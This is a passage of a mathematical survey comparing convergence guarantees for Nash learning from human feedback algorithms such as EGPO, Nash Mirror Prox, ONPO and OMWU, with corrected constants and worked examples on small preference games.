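|Y| enters in the appendix of the EGPO paper. Where the argument above used m, Zhou and colleagues bound the product by ‖P‖_∞ and then use ‖P‖_∞ ≤ |Y|. This is correct if ‖P‖_∞ means the largest row sum, since each row has |Y| entries of at most 1. But the bound on the product also holds with the largest single entry, which is at most 1 however many responses there are. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry lowers this limit to 1/2 without affecting the policy. Cen and colleagues use ‖·‖_∞ for the largest entry, and the symbol's two meanings may explain why the EGPO paper has the larger quantity.

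In the notation used here, Cen and colleagues allow η ≤ 1/(β + 2m). For the preference game, m = 1/2 and the limit is 1/(β + 1), which does not depend on |Y|. Their bounds on the duality gap also have the square of the largest entry where EGPO's have |Y|². In their result, the number of responses affects only the starting divergence. From a uniform start, this divergence is at most log |Y| per player, or about 104 for 10⁴⁵ responses, and the iteration count depends only on its logarithm.

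The log(3|Y|) in the noise floor is a different matter. The largest of many independent errors really does grow with their number, if slowly.

### Nash Mirror Prox

Two months after EGPO, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, published a rate without |Y|. This was the first version of their proximal-point paper, and its algorithm is called Nash Mirror Prox. Each half-step solves a small maximization. The trial policy is the π that maximizes

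πᵀPπ_t − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (β/γ) KL(π‖π_t),

and the real step does the same with Pπ′ in place of Pπ_t. (They call the step size η, but it is on another scale from EGPO's, so it is γ here.) In logits the solution for the trial step is

θ′ = θ_t/(1 + γ) + (γ/(1 + γ)) (θ_ref + Pπ_t/β).

This is EGPO's first half-step with ηβ = γ/(1 + γ), and the second half-steps match in the same way. For exact updates of a tabular policy, the two algorithms are therefore the same, except that they parameterize the step size differently. EGPO takes a gradient step on the penalty, while Nash Mirror Prox keeps the whole penalty inside the maximization, but for the KL divergence both updates give a weighted average of logits.

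Their theorem assumes β ≤ 1/2, a start at the reference policy and γ ≤ 2β. After K iterations,

KL(π_β‖π_K) ≤ (1 + γ)^(−K) / (2β).

At the largest step size, the rate is (1 + 2β)^(−K). Each iteration measures payoffs twice, so the rate in terms of N payoff measurements is (1 + 2β)^(−N/2). The factor 1/(2β) bounds the initial divergence. This bound holds because the equilibrium policy π_β does at least as well as the reference policy in the regularized game, so its penalty cannot exceed one half, the most it could gain in win probability.

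Tiapkin and colleagues also prove linear convergence, again with no dependence on |Y|, for the most an opponent can gain in the regularized game and for the largest error in any log-probability. The log-probability bound is a strong guarantee because it covers rare responses too, whereas an error on a response that the equilibrium almost never gives has little effect on KL(π_β‖π). Both bounds contain the square root of (1 + γ)^(−K), which halves the guaranteed rate. With β = 0.01, bringing the best opponent's gain down to 0.01 takes about 1,000 iterations by their formula.

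How much the two published bounds differ is easiest to see in numbers. With β = 0.01 and ten responses, a hundredfold reduction in the divergence takes about 9,700 iterations under EGPO's bound and about 230 under that of Nash Mirror Prox, leaving constants aside. Since the algorithms coincide, the whole difference lies in the proofs, and it comes apart as follows:

| Limit on η | What changed | Iterations |
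|---|---|---|
| 1/(β + 21) | EGPO as published, ten responses | 9,700 |
| 1/(β + 2) | largest entry (1/2) in place of the row sum (10) | 920 |
| 1/(β + 1) | no allowance for noise; the limit of Cen and colleagues | 460 |
| 1/(β + 1/2) | no matching bound on the trial policy; Nash Mirror Prox | 230 |

The argument above also gives the last line when m = 1/2, since 1 − ηβ then equals 1/(1 + 2β). EGPO with the larger step therefore has the same guarantee. Independence from |Y| is an advantage of Tiapkin and colleagues' analysis, though they present it as an advantage of their method over EGPO when there are many possible responses, as with language models.

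They also account for errors, but assume the worst case instead of random noise. Suppose each half-step gets every log-probability within ε̄ of that step's exact solution. After about log(1/ε̄)/(2β) iterations, no opponent can gain more than 4√ε̄/β in the regularized game. Lowering this bound to 0.01 at β = 0.01 requires ε̄ to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and no one trains a language model to that precision. The number of samples they prove sufficient for each gradient also grows like 1/ε̄². The theorem shows that small errors do not accumulate without limit, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how a real run behaves.

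### What the look-ahead adds when there is a penalty

With a penalty, plain mirror descent converges even without a look-ahead step. Wang and colleagues build on magnetic mirror descent, a method for which Sokota and colleagues had proved a linear rate in 2022. It has the same form as the half-step of Nash Mirror Prox, but takes it only once and so measures payoffs once per update. On the scale where the penalized term is weighted by 1/η, the theorem reads

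KL(π_β‖π_K) ≤ KL(π_β‖π_0) (1 + ηβ)^(−K), for η ≤ β/L²,

where L bounds how fast the payoffs change with the policy.

The comparison table in the EGPO paper lists this rate as (1/(1 + ηβ))^T and EGPO's as (1 − ηβ)^T. The two are nearly the same for small ηβ, but the theorems permit different values of η. Plain mirror descent requires η to shrink along with β, so ηβ is of order β², whereas extragradient allows η to stay near a constant, so ηβ is of order β.

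The identity from the convergence proof explains why. Plain self-play amounts to using the current policy as the forecast, so putting π′ = π_t gives

KL(π_β‖π_(t+1)) = (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β‖π_t) − ηβKL(π_t‖π_β) + KL(π_t‖π_(t+1)).

The helpful term KL(π′‖π_t) has vanished, and the harmful term is now the full length of the step in KL, which grows like η². The penalty's benefit grows only like ηβ, so it outweighs the harmful term only if η is at most some multiple of β, as with the toy penalty on the xy game.

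The next table shows how many payoff measurements each theorem requires for a hundredfold reduction in the divergence, again without constants. For plain mirror descent it takes L = 1/2, the same bound on the entries that the other methods get. (Tiapkin and colleagues' own comparison uses L = 1, which would raise the middle entry in the first row to 46,000.)

| Guarantee | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
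|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (magnetic mirror descent) | 117 | 11,500 | 1,150,000 |
| EGPO as published, ten responses | 1,900 | 19,300 | 193,000 |
| Predictive update (Cen and colleagues) | 97 | 930 | 9,200 |
| Optimistic update (Cen and colleagues) | 90 | 920 | 9,200 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | 51 | 470 | 4,600 |

At β = 0.01, the published EGPO bound is worse than the one for plain mirror descent, so the theorem as stated does not justify the extra half-step there. If |Y| is removed from the bound, EGPO has a large advantage that grows as β falls. Above β ≈ 0.23, however, plain mirror descent has the better guarantee per payoff measurement, because EGPO's longer step does not make up for its second measurement.

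Cen and colleagues analyse a version of the optimistic update with the penalty. They can prove convergence only for steps about half as long as those of the predictive update, but each step needs half as many payoff measurements, so both guarantees require about the same total number of measurements. In their simulations on random games with 100 moves per player, the error curves of the two methods coincided when both used η = 0.1, so the optimistic update reached the same error with half the measurements.

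All of these are upper bounds for the worst possible preferences, so they might exaggerate the difference. The three-response example gives a check. Near its equilibrium at β = 0.01 the payoffs rotate a small deviation by about ω = 0.1 radians per unit of η, as they did without the penalty. A plain step multiplies the divergence by

(1 − ηβ)² + η²ω²,

and an extragradient step by

(1 − ηβ − η²ω²)² + (1 − ηβ)²η²ω².

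With its best step size, which is close to 1, the plain method takes about 460 steps to achieve a hundredfold reduction. Extragradient with η = 1.96, the largest step size the Nash Mirror Prox theorem allows, takes about 59 steps, or 118 payoff measurements. This saving is smaller than the bounds imply. At β = 0.001, the plain method needs about 46,000 steps even with its best step size, while extragradient needs 107.

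This example has only one speed of rotation. With more responses, some deviations may rotate quickly and others hardly at all. The fast ones then limit the plain step size η to a multiple of β. Only the penalty shrinks the slow ones, and each of these short steps multiplies them by about 1 − ηβ. Extragradient helps by keeping the fast deviations under control when η is large, but it doesn't shrink the slow ones any faster at a given η.

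Both comparisons so far make the rate for plain mirror descent depend on the size of the payoffs, although only their cyclic part causes rotation. Koriyama and Liang (2026) make this precise in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They divide the margins A by β and let c be the largest entrywise error when the result is approximated as closely as possible by a table of score differences. This error is zero when score differences reproduce the margins exactly, and it is never more than 1/(2β). Their algorithm converges like (1 + γ)^(−t) for any γ up to 1/c². The bound on c therefore guarantees a rate of at least (1 + 4β²)^(−t), the same as for plain mirror descent above.

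For the three responses, the margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 around the cycle split into score differences of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 plus a constant 0.2 that no choice of scores can remove. So c = 0.2/β, and at β = 0.01 the guaranteed number of steps falls from 11,500 to about 1,800. This guarantee requires knowing c when choosing the step size. Koriyama and Liang give estimates of c that are accurate to within a constant factor, and note that c is hard to compute exactly when there are many responses.

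The algorithm is called mirror descent, but it differs from plain self-play because in every iteration the opponent first plays its exact best reply to the current policy, and the policy then updates against that reply. In EGPO's terms, this is a trial step with η = 1/β followed by a much shorter real step, and it measures payoffs twice. The result is therefore better evidence that the cyclic part of the preferences determines the difficulty than that one measurement per step is enough.

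Another of their theorems shows that no look-ahead is needed if c is below 1. Both players can then repeatedly switch to their best replies, without a term that keeps the new policy near the old one, and each reply reduces the distance to the equilibrium to at most c times its previous value. Any β above 1/2 is enough, whatever the preferences. In the three-response example, β above 0.2 suffices, but a penalty that strong keeps the policy close to its reference. At β = 0.2, the equilibrium still has a duality gap of about 0.086 in the original game, compared with 0.133 for the uniform starting policy.

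## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game

The linear rates for the regularized game describe convergence to its own equilibrium, π_β, not to the Nash policy π*. Look-ahead methods can reach π* either by keeping the penalty and making β so small that the bias no longer matters, or by dropping the penalty and relying on the look-ahead step alone to stop the circling.

### A penalty small enough to ignore

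Theorem 2 of Zhou and colleagues leaves EGPO's update as it is and chooses β to suit the accuracy required. Let ε be the largest acceptable duality gap in the original game. Start from a uniform reference policy, assume exact payoffs, and set

β = ε / (4 log|Y|), with η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1).

Then the current policy and the trial policy both have a duality gap of at most ε after a number of updates of order 1/(ηε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

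The proof allots half of ε to the bias and half to the error that training has not yet removed. For any two policies, the payoffs of the original and regularized games differ by β(KL(π₁‖π_ref) − KL(π₂‖π_ref)). No policy is further than log|Y| from the uniform one in KL divergence, so this difference is at most β log|Y|. A duality gap is the difference between two payoffs, which gives

DualGap(π) ≤ DualGap_β(π) + 2β log|Y|.

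The chosen β makes the last term exactly ε/2. For the other half, EGPO's linear rate bounds the regularized gap after T updates by

(2|Y|²/β + 4/η) log|Y| (1 − ηβ)^T.

If Q stands for everything before the power, this falls below ε/2 after at most log(2Q/ε)/(ηβ) updates. Substituting for β gives 4 log|Y| log(2Q/ε)/(ηε). The error shrinks at a linear rate for a fixed β, but here β is proportional to ε. Halving ε therefore also halves the speed, so the number of updates grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

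With ten responses and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.0011 and the formula gives 353,000 updates. Most of these come from the factors of |Y|, and the theorem does not need them. The step-size limit can be 1/(β + 1/2), as in the regularized game. The |Y|² disappears if one bounds the original gap directly. Moving from π_β to π changes each response's margin by at most half the ℓ₁ distance between the two policies, so Pinsker's inequality gives

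DualGap(π) ≤ 2β log|Y| + √(2 KL(π_β‖π)).

This version needs about 5,600 updates for ten responses, and about 330,000 for the 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses.

Plain mirror descent can use the same approach, but its step size must shrink along with β, so the product ηβ is of order ε². Reaching the same target with ten responses then takes about 2.6 million updates. Chen and colleagues accordingly list an update count of order 1/ε² for Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), which is built on plain mirror descent, whereas the EGPO paper reports only that MPO converges in the limit.

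The bias bound is conservative. In the three-response example with β = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.022, while the regularized equilibrium's actual gap is 0.006.

Another option is to keep β fixed and update the reference policy. COMAL solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. MPO, as Chen and colleagues implement it, resets the reference to the current policy every 1,000 steps. If training solves each game exactly, each round is one proximal point step on the original game with η = 1/β, so the bias shrinks from round to round. On the three responses with β = 0.1, the divergence from the Nash policy falls from 0.087 to 0.038 in the first round, and close to equilibrium it halves with each further round. According to Zhang and colleagues, COMAL is guaranteed to converge in the limit, but the guarantee gives no rate. Each round also requires its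 own training run.

### Dropping the penalty

Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies optimistic mirror descent to the original game. It maintains a base policy π′_t and a look-ahead policy π_t. At each step,

π_t maximizes πᵀPπ_(t−1) − (1/η) KL(π‖π′_t),

π′_(t+1) maximizes πᵀPπ_t − (1/η) KL(π‖π′_t).

For a tabular policy with exact payoffs, this is the same update as OMWU. The ONPO paper's Theorem 2 concerns the average policy π̄ of π_1, …, π_T. Let D be the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the starting policy, which is log|Y| for a uniform start. With η = min(1/2, √D), the theorem states that

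DualGap(π̄) ≤ 4√D / T.

The order 1/T is right, though the constant needs a correction. The proof starts from the fact that the base policy's logits change by ηPπ_t at each step. Taking the inner product of that change with ρ − π_t, where ρ is any rival policy, gives an exact identity:

ηρᵀAπ_t = KL(ρ‖π′_t) − KL(ρ‖π′_(t+1)) + KL(π_t‖π′_(t+1)) − KL(π_t‖π′_t).

The left side is η times the margin by which ρ beats π_t. Over all steps, the first two terms on the right telescope and contribute at most D. The term KL(π_t‖π′_(t+1)) is the forecast error, the divergence between the policy built on the old payoff and the base policy updated with the new payoff. The last term, the length of the look-ahead, lowers the total.

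Plain self-play has no look-ahead, so the last term is zero, and the term before it is of order η² at every step. Keeping the total small requires shrinking η like 1/√T, and the average policy's gap then falls only like 1/√T.

With a forecast, the logits of π_t and π′_(t+1) differ by η times the change in payoffs, r_t − r_(t−1), where r_t = Pπ_t. The forecast error is therefore at most ½η²‖r_t − r_(t−1)‖²_∞, in which ‖·‖_∞ stands for the largest entry in absolute value. Now add every forecast error once more and subtract it again. The subtracted errors and the look-ahead terms together connect π_(t−1) to π_t by way of π′_t, so by Pinsker's inequality each such pair is at least a quarter of the squared ℓ₁ distance between π_(t−1) and π_t. Dividing by η gives the inequality that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work on online learning:

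Σ ρᵀAπ_t ≤ D/η + η Σ ‖r_t − r_(t−1)‖²_∞ − (1/(4η)) Σ ‖π_t − π_(t−1)‖₁².

The last sum starts at t = 2, and the first forecast r_0 is zero.

This is where self-play helps. The payoffs are win probabilities against the policy itself, so no payoff can change by more than the policy does:

‖r_t − r_(t−1)‖_∞ ≤ ‖π_t − π_(t−1)‖₁.

If η ≤ 1/2, then η ≤ 1/(4η), and the negative sum cancels the positive one from the second step on. Only D/η and one term from the first step remain, and neither grows with T. Dividing by T gives the average margin of the best rival, and doubling that gives the duality gap. The argument would fail against an unrelated opponent, because the payoffs could change even when the policy didn't.

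The printed constant would require η = √D, for which D/η = √D. But D is at least log 2 even when there are only two responses, so √D exceeds 1/2 and the rule always selects η = 1/2. The proof then gives

DualGap(π̄) ≤ (4D + 1) / T.

A simple game confirms that the printed bound is too low. Suppose one of ten responses always beats the other nine, which tie with one another. From a uniform start with η = 1/2, the gap of the average policy settles at about 8.8/T, which is above the printed bound of 6.1/T but below the corrected bound of 10.2/T. The advantage over plain self-play remains after the correction. With ten responses, the corrected bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 1,000 steps, while the paper's bound for plain self-play requires 368,000.

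### A linear rate when the Nash policy is unique

The version of the ONPO paper published at NeurIPS in 2025 adds a theorem about the last iterate, which is the policy that developers would actually deploy. If the Nash policy is unique and η ≤ 1/8, then

KL(π*‖π_t) ≤ O(C^(−t)) for some constant C > 1.

Zhang and colleagues take the proof from *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which studied matrix games in general with a uniform starting policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) had earlier proved that OMWU converges to a unique equilibrium, but did not give a convergence rate.

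The identity from the average-policy proof is useful here too, with ρ = π*. The Nash policy never loses, so the left side cannot be negative, and the divergence from π* can rise by at most the forecast error minus the look-ahead term. For η ≤ 1/8, Wei and colleagues bound the forecast error and obtain

KL(π*‖π′_(t+1)) ≤ KL(π*‖π′_t) − KL(π′_(t+1)‖π_t) − (15/16) KL(π_t‖π′_t) + (1/16) KL(π′_t‖π_(t−1)).

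The only positive correction, the last term, is a sixteenth of something that the previous step subtracted in full. So the sum

KL(π*‖π′_t) + (1/16) KL(π′_t‖π_(t−1))

falls at every step, by at least 15/16 of the KL distance that the policies have just covered.

The argument so far holds even if the Nash policy is not unique. Uniqueness is needed for the next part, which shows that the policies keep moving while they are still far from π*. A unique Nash policy beats every response to which it gives zero probability by some fixed margin, so the probability of those responses falls by a constant factor per step. Uniqueness also rules out policies far from π* against which every margin is nearly zero.

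The game with one dominant response shows the theorem at work. Each step at η = 1/8 multiplies the odds of the winning response by e^(1/16), or about 1.064, and in the long run the divergence from the Nash policy shrinks by the same factor. (Plain self-play does as well here, because the game has no cycle.)

In general, the guaranteed rate is far slower. Let n be the number of responses and p the smallest probability that π* gives to any response it uses. Chen and colleagues quote the rate in Wei and colleagues' theorem as containing the factor n^(−3/p). For the three responses, where p = 1/6, this factor is 3^(−18), or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The theorem also allows for a burn-in period before the linear rate sets in, and the bound on its length contains n^(4/p), here about 3 × 10¹¹.

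### A linear rate when some equilibrium has full support

Chen and colleagues replace uniqueness with a different premise, that the game has at least one equilibrium that uses every response. There may be infinitely many others. The method is again OMWU. (Two equations early in their paper assign the payoffs to the two sets of logits differently, but the proof and the experiments use the same update as ONPO.)

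When a game has several equilibria and at least one has full support, OMWU approaches the one closest to its starting policy in KL divergence. Every equilibrium π of such a game satisfies Aπ = 0, so an update changes KL(π‖π′_t) by the same amount for all of them, and the equilibrium that starts closest, π*, stays closest. If the starting policy is uniform, π* is the most evenly spread equilibrium. For example, if the three-response game gains two paraphrases of c, any division of c's probability of one half among the three wordings is an equilibrium, and OMWU approaches the one that gives each wording a sixth.

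Three constants describe the game:

- p, the smallest probability in π*;
- m, the largest entry of A in absolute value;
- C_A, the smallest ratio, over all policies π outside equilibrium, of the largest entry of Aπ in absolute value to the ℓ₁ distance between π and the equilibrium closest to it in the same sense.

C_A measures how strongly the payoffs react when a policy is off balance. On the three responses it is 0.15.

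The theorem holds for any full-support starting policy and any η < 1/(2m), so step sizes below 1 are always allowed. Let D₀ be the starting divergence KL(π*‖π′_1). There is a burn-in time

T₀ = O( D₀³ (ηm)² n² / ((1 − 4η²m²) C_A⁴ p⁶) · max{1, C_A² p⁴ n / (ηm)²}³ )

such that, for a positive constant c and every t ≥ T₀,

KL(π*‖π′_t) ≤ p · exp( −c (1 − 4η²m²) η² p³ C_A² (t − T₀) ).

The printed theorem divides the rate by 1 − 4η²m², whereas this formula multiplies the rate by it. The proof supports multiplication, and division would make convergence infinitely fast as η approached its limit. Linear convergence in the KL divergence also implies linear convergence in the duality gap, which is at most √(2 KL(π*‖π′_t)).

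Like the argument of Wei and colleagues, the proof follows a quantity that falls at every step,

Θ_t = KL(π*‖π′_t) + 4η²m² KL(π′_t‖π_(t−1)).

Θ_t falls by at least (1 − 4η²m²) times KL(π_t‖π′_t) + KL(π′_(t+1)‖π_t), so progress can stall only if the policies hardly move. If some response has both a sizeable probability and a sizeable margin, the policies move, and Θ_t falls by at least a constant times (η × probability × margin)².

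The difficult case is a policy whose common responses are nearly balanced against one another, while a response that would beat them is very rare. For example, suppose a policy for the three-response game almost always answers a. Response c beats this policy by a margin of about 0.1, but if c has probability 10⁻⁶, the policy barely changes from one step to the next and Θ_t barely falls.

The rare response still grows. At η = 1 its logit gains 0.1 per step on that of a, so its probability rises by about 10% per step, and it becomes common after about 138 steps. Starting from 10⁻¹², a probability a million times smaller, would only double the number of steps. Chen and colleagues call this growth escape. To analyze it, they track a second quantity, which is essentially the sum over all responses of each one's margin times the amount by which its log-probability falls short of that in π*. This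 quantity is large when winning responses are rare, and during a stall each step lowers it by roughly the square of η times the largest margin. A weighted combination of this quantity and Θ_t falls steadily whether or not the policies are moving much, and they derive T₀ from this decrease. They say they know of no earlier formal analysis of the escape.

The burn-in ends when Θ_t drops below p. Every response then has a probability of at least p/5, so none is rare enough to cause another stall. After that, each step reduces Θ_t by a fraction of order η²p³C_A². Two factors of p come from squaring the probability of the rarest response, and the third comes from converting a divergence into an ℓ₁ distance. Chen and colleagues plot the decrease in Θ_t per step for a run on a three-way cycle, started near a corner. The decrease oscillates at first and then decays almost linearly on a logarithmic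 scale. The three-response run from a uniform start has no burn-in, because its initial divergence of 0.087 is already below p = 0.167.

Where both theorems apply, the new one is much stronger. For the three responses, it replaces the factor of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the older rate with p³, or about 0.005. The bound is still loose. Ignoring constants, it gives a rate of about 10⁻⁴η², while near the equilibrium the divergence actually shrinks by about 0.01η² per step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither phase of their analysis is tight.

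### Convergence without either premise

The dominant-response game has a unique Nash policy but no full-support equilibrium, and the game with three wordings of c has a full-support equilibrium but more than one Nash policy. Many games have neither a unique Nash policy nor a full-support equilibrium. For these, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves that OMWU still converges to some equilibrium from any full-support start if η is below 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast the payoffs change with the policies. The theorem gives no convergence rate, but it covers any η below 2/3 in the preference game, where L is at most 1/2.

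In 1980, Popov proved the corresponding result for the Euclidean version of the optimistic update. He showed that successive points get closer together, so the update must leave in place any point they keep returning to. Euclidean steps leave only equilibria in place, but multiplicative updates also leave every single-response policy in place, because a response with probability zero stays at zero. Orabona therefore had to show that no response with probability zero in the limit policy would beat that policy, and found that part of the proof with the help of ChatGPT 5.5.

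### The guarantees side by side

Published comparisons omit some of the guarantees that hold for ONPO. The table in the EGPO paper lists ONPO as having no last-iterate guarantee, and Zhou and colleagues call EGPO the only algorithm with a finite-time last-iterate guarantee for the original game. Both statements predate ONPO's last-iterate theorem. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues still credited ONPO with only a bound on the average, but credited OMWU with a linear rate. For tabular policies and exact payoffs, ONPO and OMWU use the same update, so every theorem about either applies to both.

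The table below also includes Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), the plain mirror-descent method that preceded ONPO. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove that with suitably decreasing step sizes, INPO's last policy approaches the regularized equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. They assume that the log-ratio between any policy reached in training and the reference policy stays within a fixed bound.

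All the entries are for tabular policies with exact payoffs, an initial policy with full support and small enough step sizes. The last column lists each theorem's additional assumptions.

| Method | Game | Iterate | Rate | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | original | average | gap ≤ 4√D/√T | none |
| INPO | regularized | last | KL of order 1/(β²T) | bounded log-ratios |
| MPO, fixed reference | regularized | last | KL shrinks like (1 + ηβ)^(−T), η of order β | none |
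| MPO or COMAL, moving reference | original | last | converges, no rate | training solves each regularized game |
| EGPO, Theorem 1 | regularized | last | KL shrinks like (1 − ηβ)^T | none |
| EGPO, Theorem 2 | original | last | gap ε after order 1/(ηε) updates | uniform reference policy, β proportional to ε |
| ONPO, Theorem 2 (corrected) | original | average | gap ≤ (4D + 1)/T | none |
| ONPO, Theorem 3 | original | last | linear | unique Nash policy |
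| OMWU, Chen and colleagues | original | last | linear after a burn-in | some equilibrium has full support |
| OMWU, Orabona | original | last | converges, no rate | none |

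## What the rates for the original game assume

The linear rates for optimistic updates in the original game depend on properties of the preferences. Chen and colleagues assume that at least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the Nash policy is unique. A developer could not check either assumption for a language model, so it matters how often each is likely to hold and what happens when it fails.

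### Full support puts gibberish on level terms

If a game has a full-support equilibrium, every Nash policy π satisfies Aπ = 0, so every response wins exactly half the time against π. For a language model, these responses include answers to other questions and strings of random characters.

Adding one bad response to the three-response example is enough to break the premise, because the Nash policy is still unique but no longer has full support. Suppose the new response, d, loses to each of a, b and c with probability 0.9. The policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2, 0) is still a Nash policy, since a, b and c break even against it and d wins only 10% of the time. Any policy that sometimes answers d loses to this policy on average, so it can't be a Nash policy. Without d, the game is the three-response game again, which has only one solution.

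OMWU quickly drives the probability of d toward zero. Against a policy π, the margin of d is −0.4(1 − π(d)), and the average margin of the other three, weighted by their Nash probabilities, is 0.4π(d). The difference is always −0.4, so at η = 1 the odds of d fall by a third at every step and are below 1% of their starting value after twelve steps. But the proof does not apply here, because the smallest equilibrium probability p is now zero and the bound on the burn-in time contains 1/p⁶. Chen and colleagues bound the time a rare response takes to come back, and d should never come back. They acknowledge that their result does not cover every preference matrix.

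### Even and odd numbers of responses

A full-support equilibrium requires a policy with Aπ = 0, which is impossible if the determinant of A is nonzero. For four responses, the determinant is the square of

A_ab A_cd − A_ac A_bd + A_ad A_bc.

In the example with d this is 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.24. It is zero only if the six win probabilities satisfy an exact equation, which almost any small change to one of them would break. The same holds for any even number of responses, because the determinant of a skew-symmetric matrix of even size is the square of a polynomial in the margins. A generic game with an even number of responses therefore has no full-support equilibrium.

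When n is odd, the determinant is always zero, since det A = det Aᵀ = det(−A) = −det A. Some nonzero vector v therefore solves Av = 0, but it can be rescaled into a policy only if its entries all have the same sign. Suppose the margins are random, independent and symmetric around zero. Reversing every margin that involves one response gives an equally likely matrix and flips the sign of that response's entry in v. All sign patterns are therefore equally likely, and the chance that the n signs agree is 2^(1−n). This is a quarter for three responses and about one in a thousand for eleven. Real preferences are not random draws, but a response that loses to nearly all the others makes full support even less likely.

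The premises also contradict each other when the number of responses is even, because a full-support equilibrium then cannot be unique. A full-support equilibrium π satisfies Aπ = 0. Since a skew-symmetric matrix has even rank, the solutions in an even-sized game form a space of at least two dimensions, which contains infinitely many other equilibria near π. Chen and colleagues test their theory on games with 10 and 100 responses, drawing m random policies and constructing a matrix that makes each one an equilibrium. When m is at least one, these games have a full-support equilibrium by design, and therefore infinitely many equilibria. When m = 0, they note that a full-support equilibrium may not exist, and with an even number of responses it almost never does.

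### How common is a unique Nash policy?

Almost every symmetric zero-sum game has just one equilibrium strategy, and only matrices with exact coincidences among their entries can have more. This classical result contradicts Chen and colleagues, who motivate their theorem by stating, without proof, that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria.

A game has only one Nash policy if the matrix of margins among every even-sized set of responses has a nonzero determinant. This condition excludes only games that satisfy one of a finite list of exact equations. A Nash policy breaks even against each response it uses, so under this condition it must use an odd number of them. Leaving out any one of these responses gives an even-sized set, whose determinant is nonzero, so the break-even equations have only one solution that sums to one. At most one Nash policy therefore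 uses exactly that set of responses. But if there were two Nash policies, every mixture of the two would also be a Nash policy, and all these mixtures would use the same responses, which is a contradiction.

For a generic matrix, uniqueness is therefore a much weaker requirement than full support. But the matrices that matter for language models are not generic. A model can produce responses that differ only in spacing or punctuation, which people judge to be equally good, and such indistinguishable responses lead to infinitely many equilibria. Chen and colleagues may therefore be right about practice, though for a reason that does not apply to generic matrices.

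Suppose instead that people can barely tell the wordings apart. Split c into c₁ and c₂, and let c₁ beat c₂ 51% of the time. The Nash policy is now unique and gives c₂ zero probability. At η = 1, OMWU lowers the odds of c₂ against c₁ by only about 0.5% per step near the equilibrium, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 900 steps. A policy that splits c's probability evenly between c₁ and c₂ is 0.35 away from the Nash policy in KL divergence, but its duality gap is only 0.005. Near-ties like this slow convergence to the Nash policy but do little to weaken the policy against an opponent.

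### What the constants do as the game grows

If there are n = 10 responses, each with probability p = 1/10, the rate in Wei and colleagues' paper contains the factor n^(−3/p) = 10⁻³⁰, while Chen and colleagues' rate has p³ = 10⁻³ instead. Leaving aside other constants, the bound on the burn-in time is 10⁴⁰ in Wei and colleagues' paper and n²/p⁶ = 10⁸ in Chen and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' last-iterate theorem relies on Wei and colleagues' proof, so its constant C may exceed 1 by only about 10⁻³⁰.

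Replacing an exponential with a polynomial greatly improves the bound for a game with ten responses, but doesn't make it useful for a language model. With full support, p is at most 1/n, and the number of responses n grows exponentially with response length. For the 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses, p³ is at most 10⁻¹³⁵.

### A hundred tokens

The small-penalty theorem of Zhou and colleagues needs neither full support nor uniqueness, but its penalty β and its limit on the step size both depend on the number of responses, |Y|. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, |Y| is about 10⁴⁷⁰ and log|Y| is about 1,082. For a duality gap of 0.1, the theorem sets β = 0.1/(4 × 1,082), or about 0.00002. It also limits the step size to about 1/(2|Y|), or roughly 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which implies more updates than any computer could carry out.

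The step-size limit is an artefact of the proof. With the limit 1/(β + 1/2) and the direct bound on the gap, the same target takes about 296,000 updates, even for 10⁴⁷⁰ responses. That is still far from practice, where, according to Zhang and colleagues, training typically runs for something like three iterations. (Their own bound on the average policy, after correction, would allow a gap of about 1,440 at that point. No gap can exceed 1.)

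The theorem needs a tiny β because it covers every possible rival policy. A rival ρ can beat the regularized game's equilibrium π_β by a margin of at most β KL(ρ‖π_ref), so β must be small enough to cover even the most distant rivals. These always give one particular string, which in most cases is gibberish, and lie at a divergence of 1,082 from the uniform policy. If a developer cares only about rivals within a divergence of 10 from the reference policy, β = 0.0025 gives the same protection against bias, and about 2,400 exact updates are enough to ensure that no such rival wins more than 55% of the time. That range is already generous, since a rival that kept only the best one in 22,000 of the reference policy's answers would just reach its edge. This narrower guarantee also works for any reference policy, whereas the published theorem needs a uniform one, which for a language model means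 random tokens.

Another reason not to take β = 0.00002 literally is that the penalty becomes too weak to keep the policy near the responses on which the preference model is reliable. At that weight, a response that wins one percentage point more often than another has its odds multiplied by about e⁴³³.

So the bound is not useful for deciding how long to train. It does show that the training required grows with the logarithm of the number of responses rather than the number itself, at least when updates are tabular and exact. It also shows that most of that training is needed to guard against opposing policies that nobody would build.

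### A stall of any length

A linear rate with an unspecified constant doesn't tell us how many steps convergence takes. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that for OMWU this number has no upper limit across games, even if each player has only two moves. In their game, the first player's losses are 1/2 + δ and 1/2 for the first move, and 0 and 1 for the second. The equilibrium is unique and uses every move, but the first player makes the second move with a probability of only about δ. For any fixed step size η below a certain limit, the duality gap is still above a positive constant at some step later than a constant times 1/(ηδ). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound that depends only on the number of moves and the number of steps can shrink to zero.

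This is not a preference game, because the players have different moves. A preference game with two responses cannot stall in this way, because a small margin between the responses slows learning but also reduces how much a player loses by choosing the worse one. If one response beats the other by a margin m, OMWU from a uniform start has a gap of 2m/(1 + e^(ηmt)) after t steps, which is at most 0.56/(ηt) for any m.

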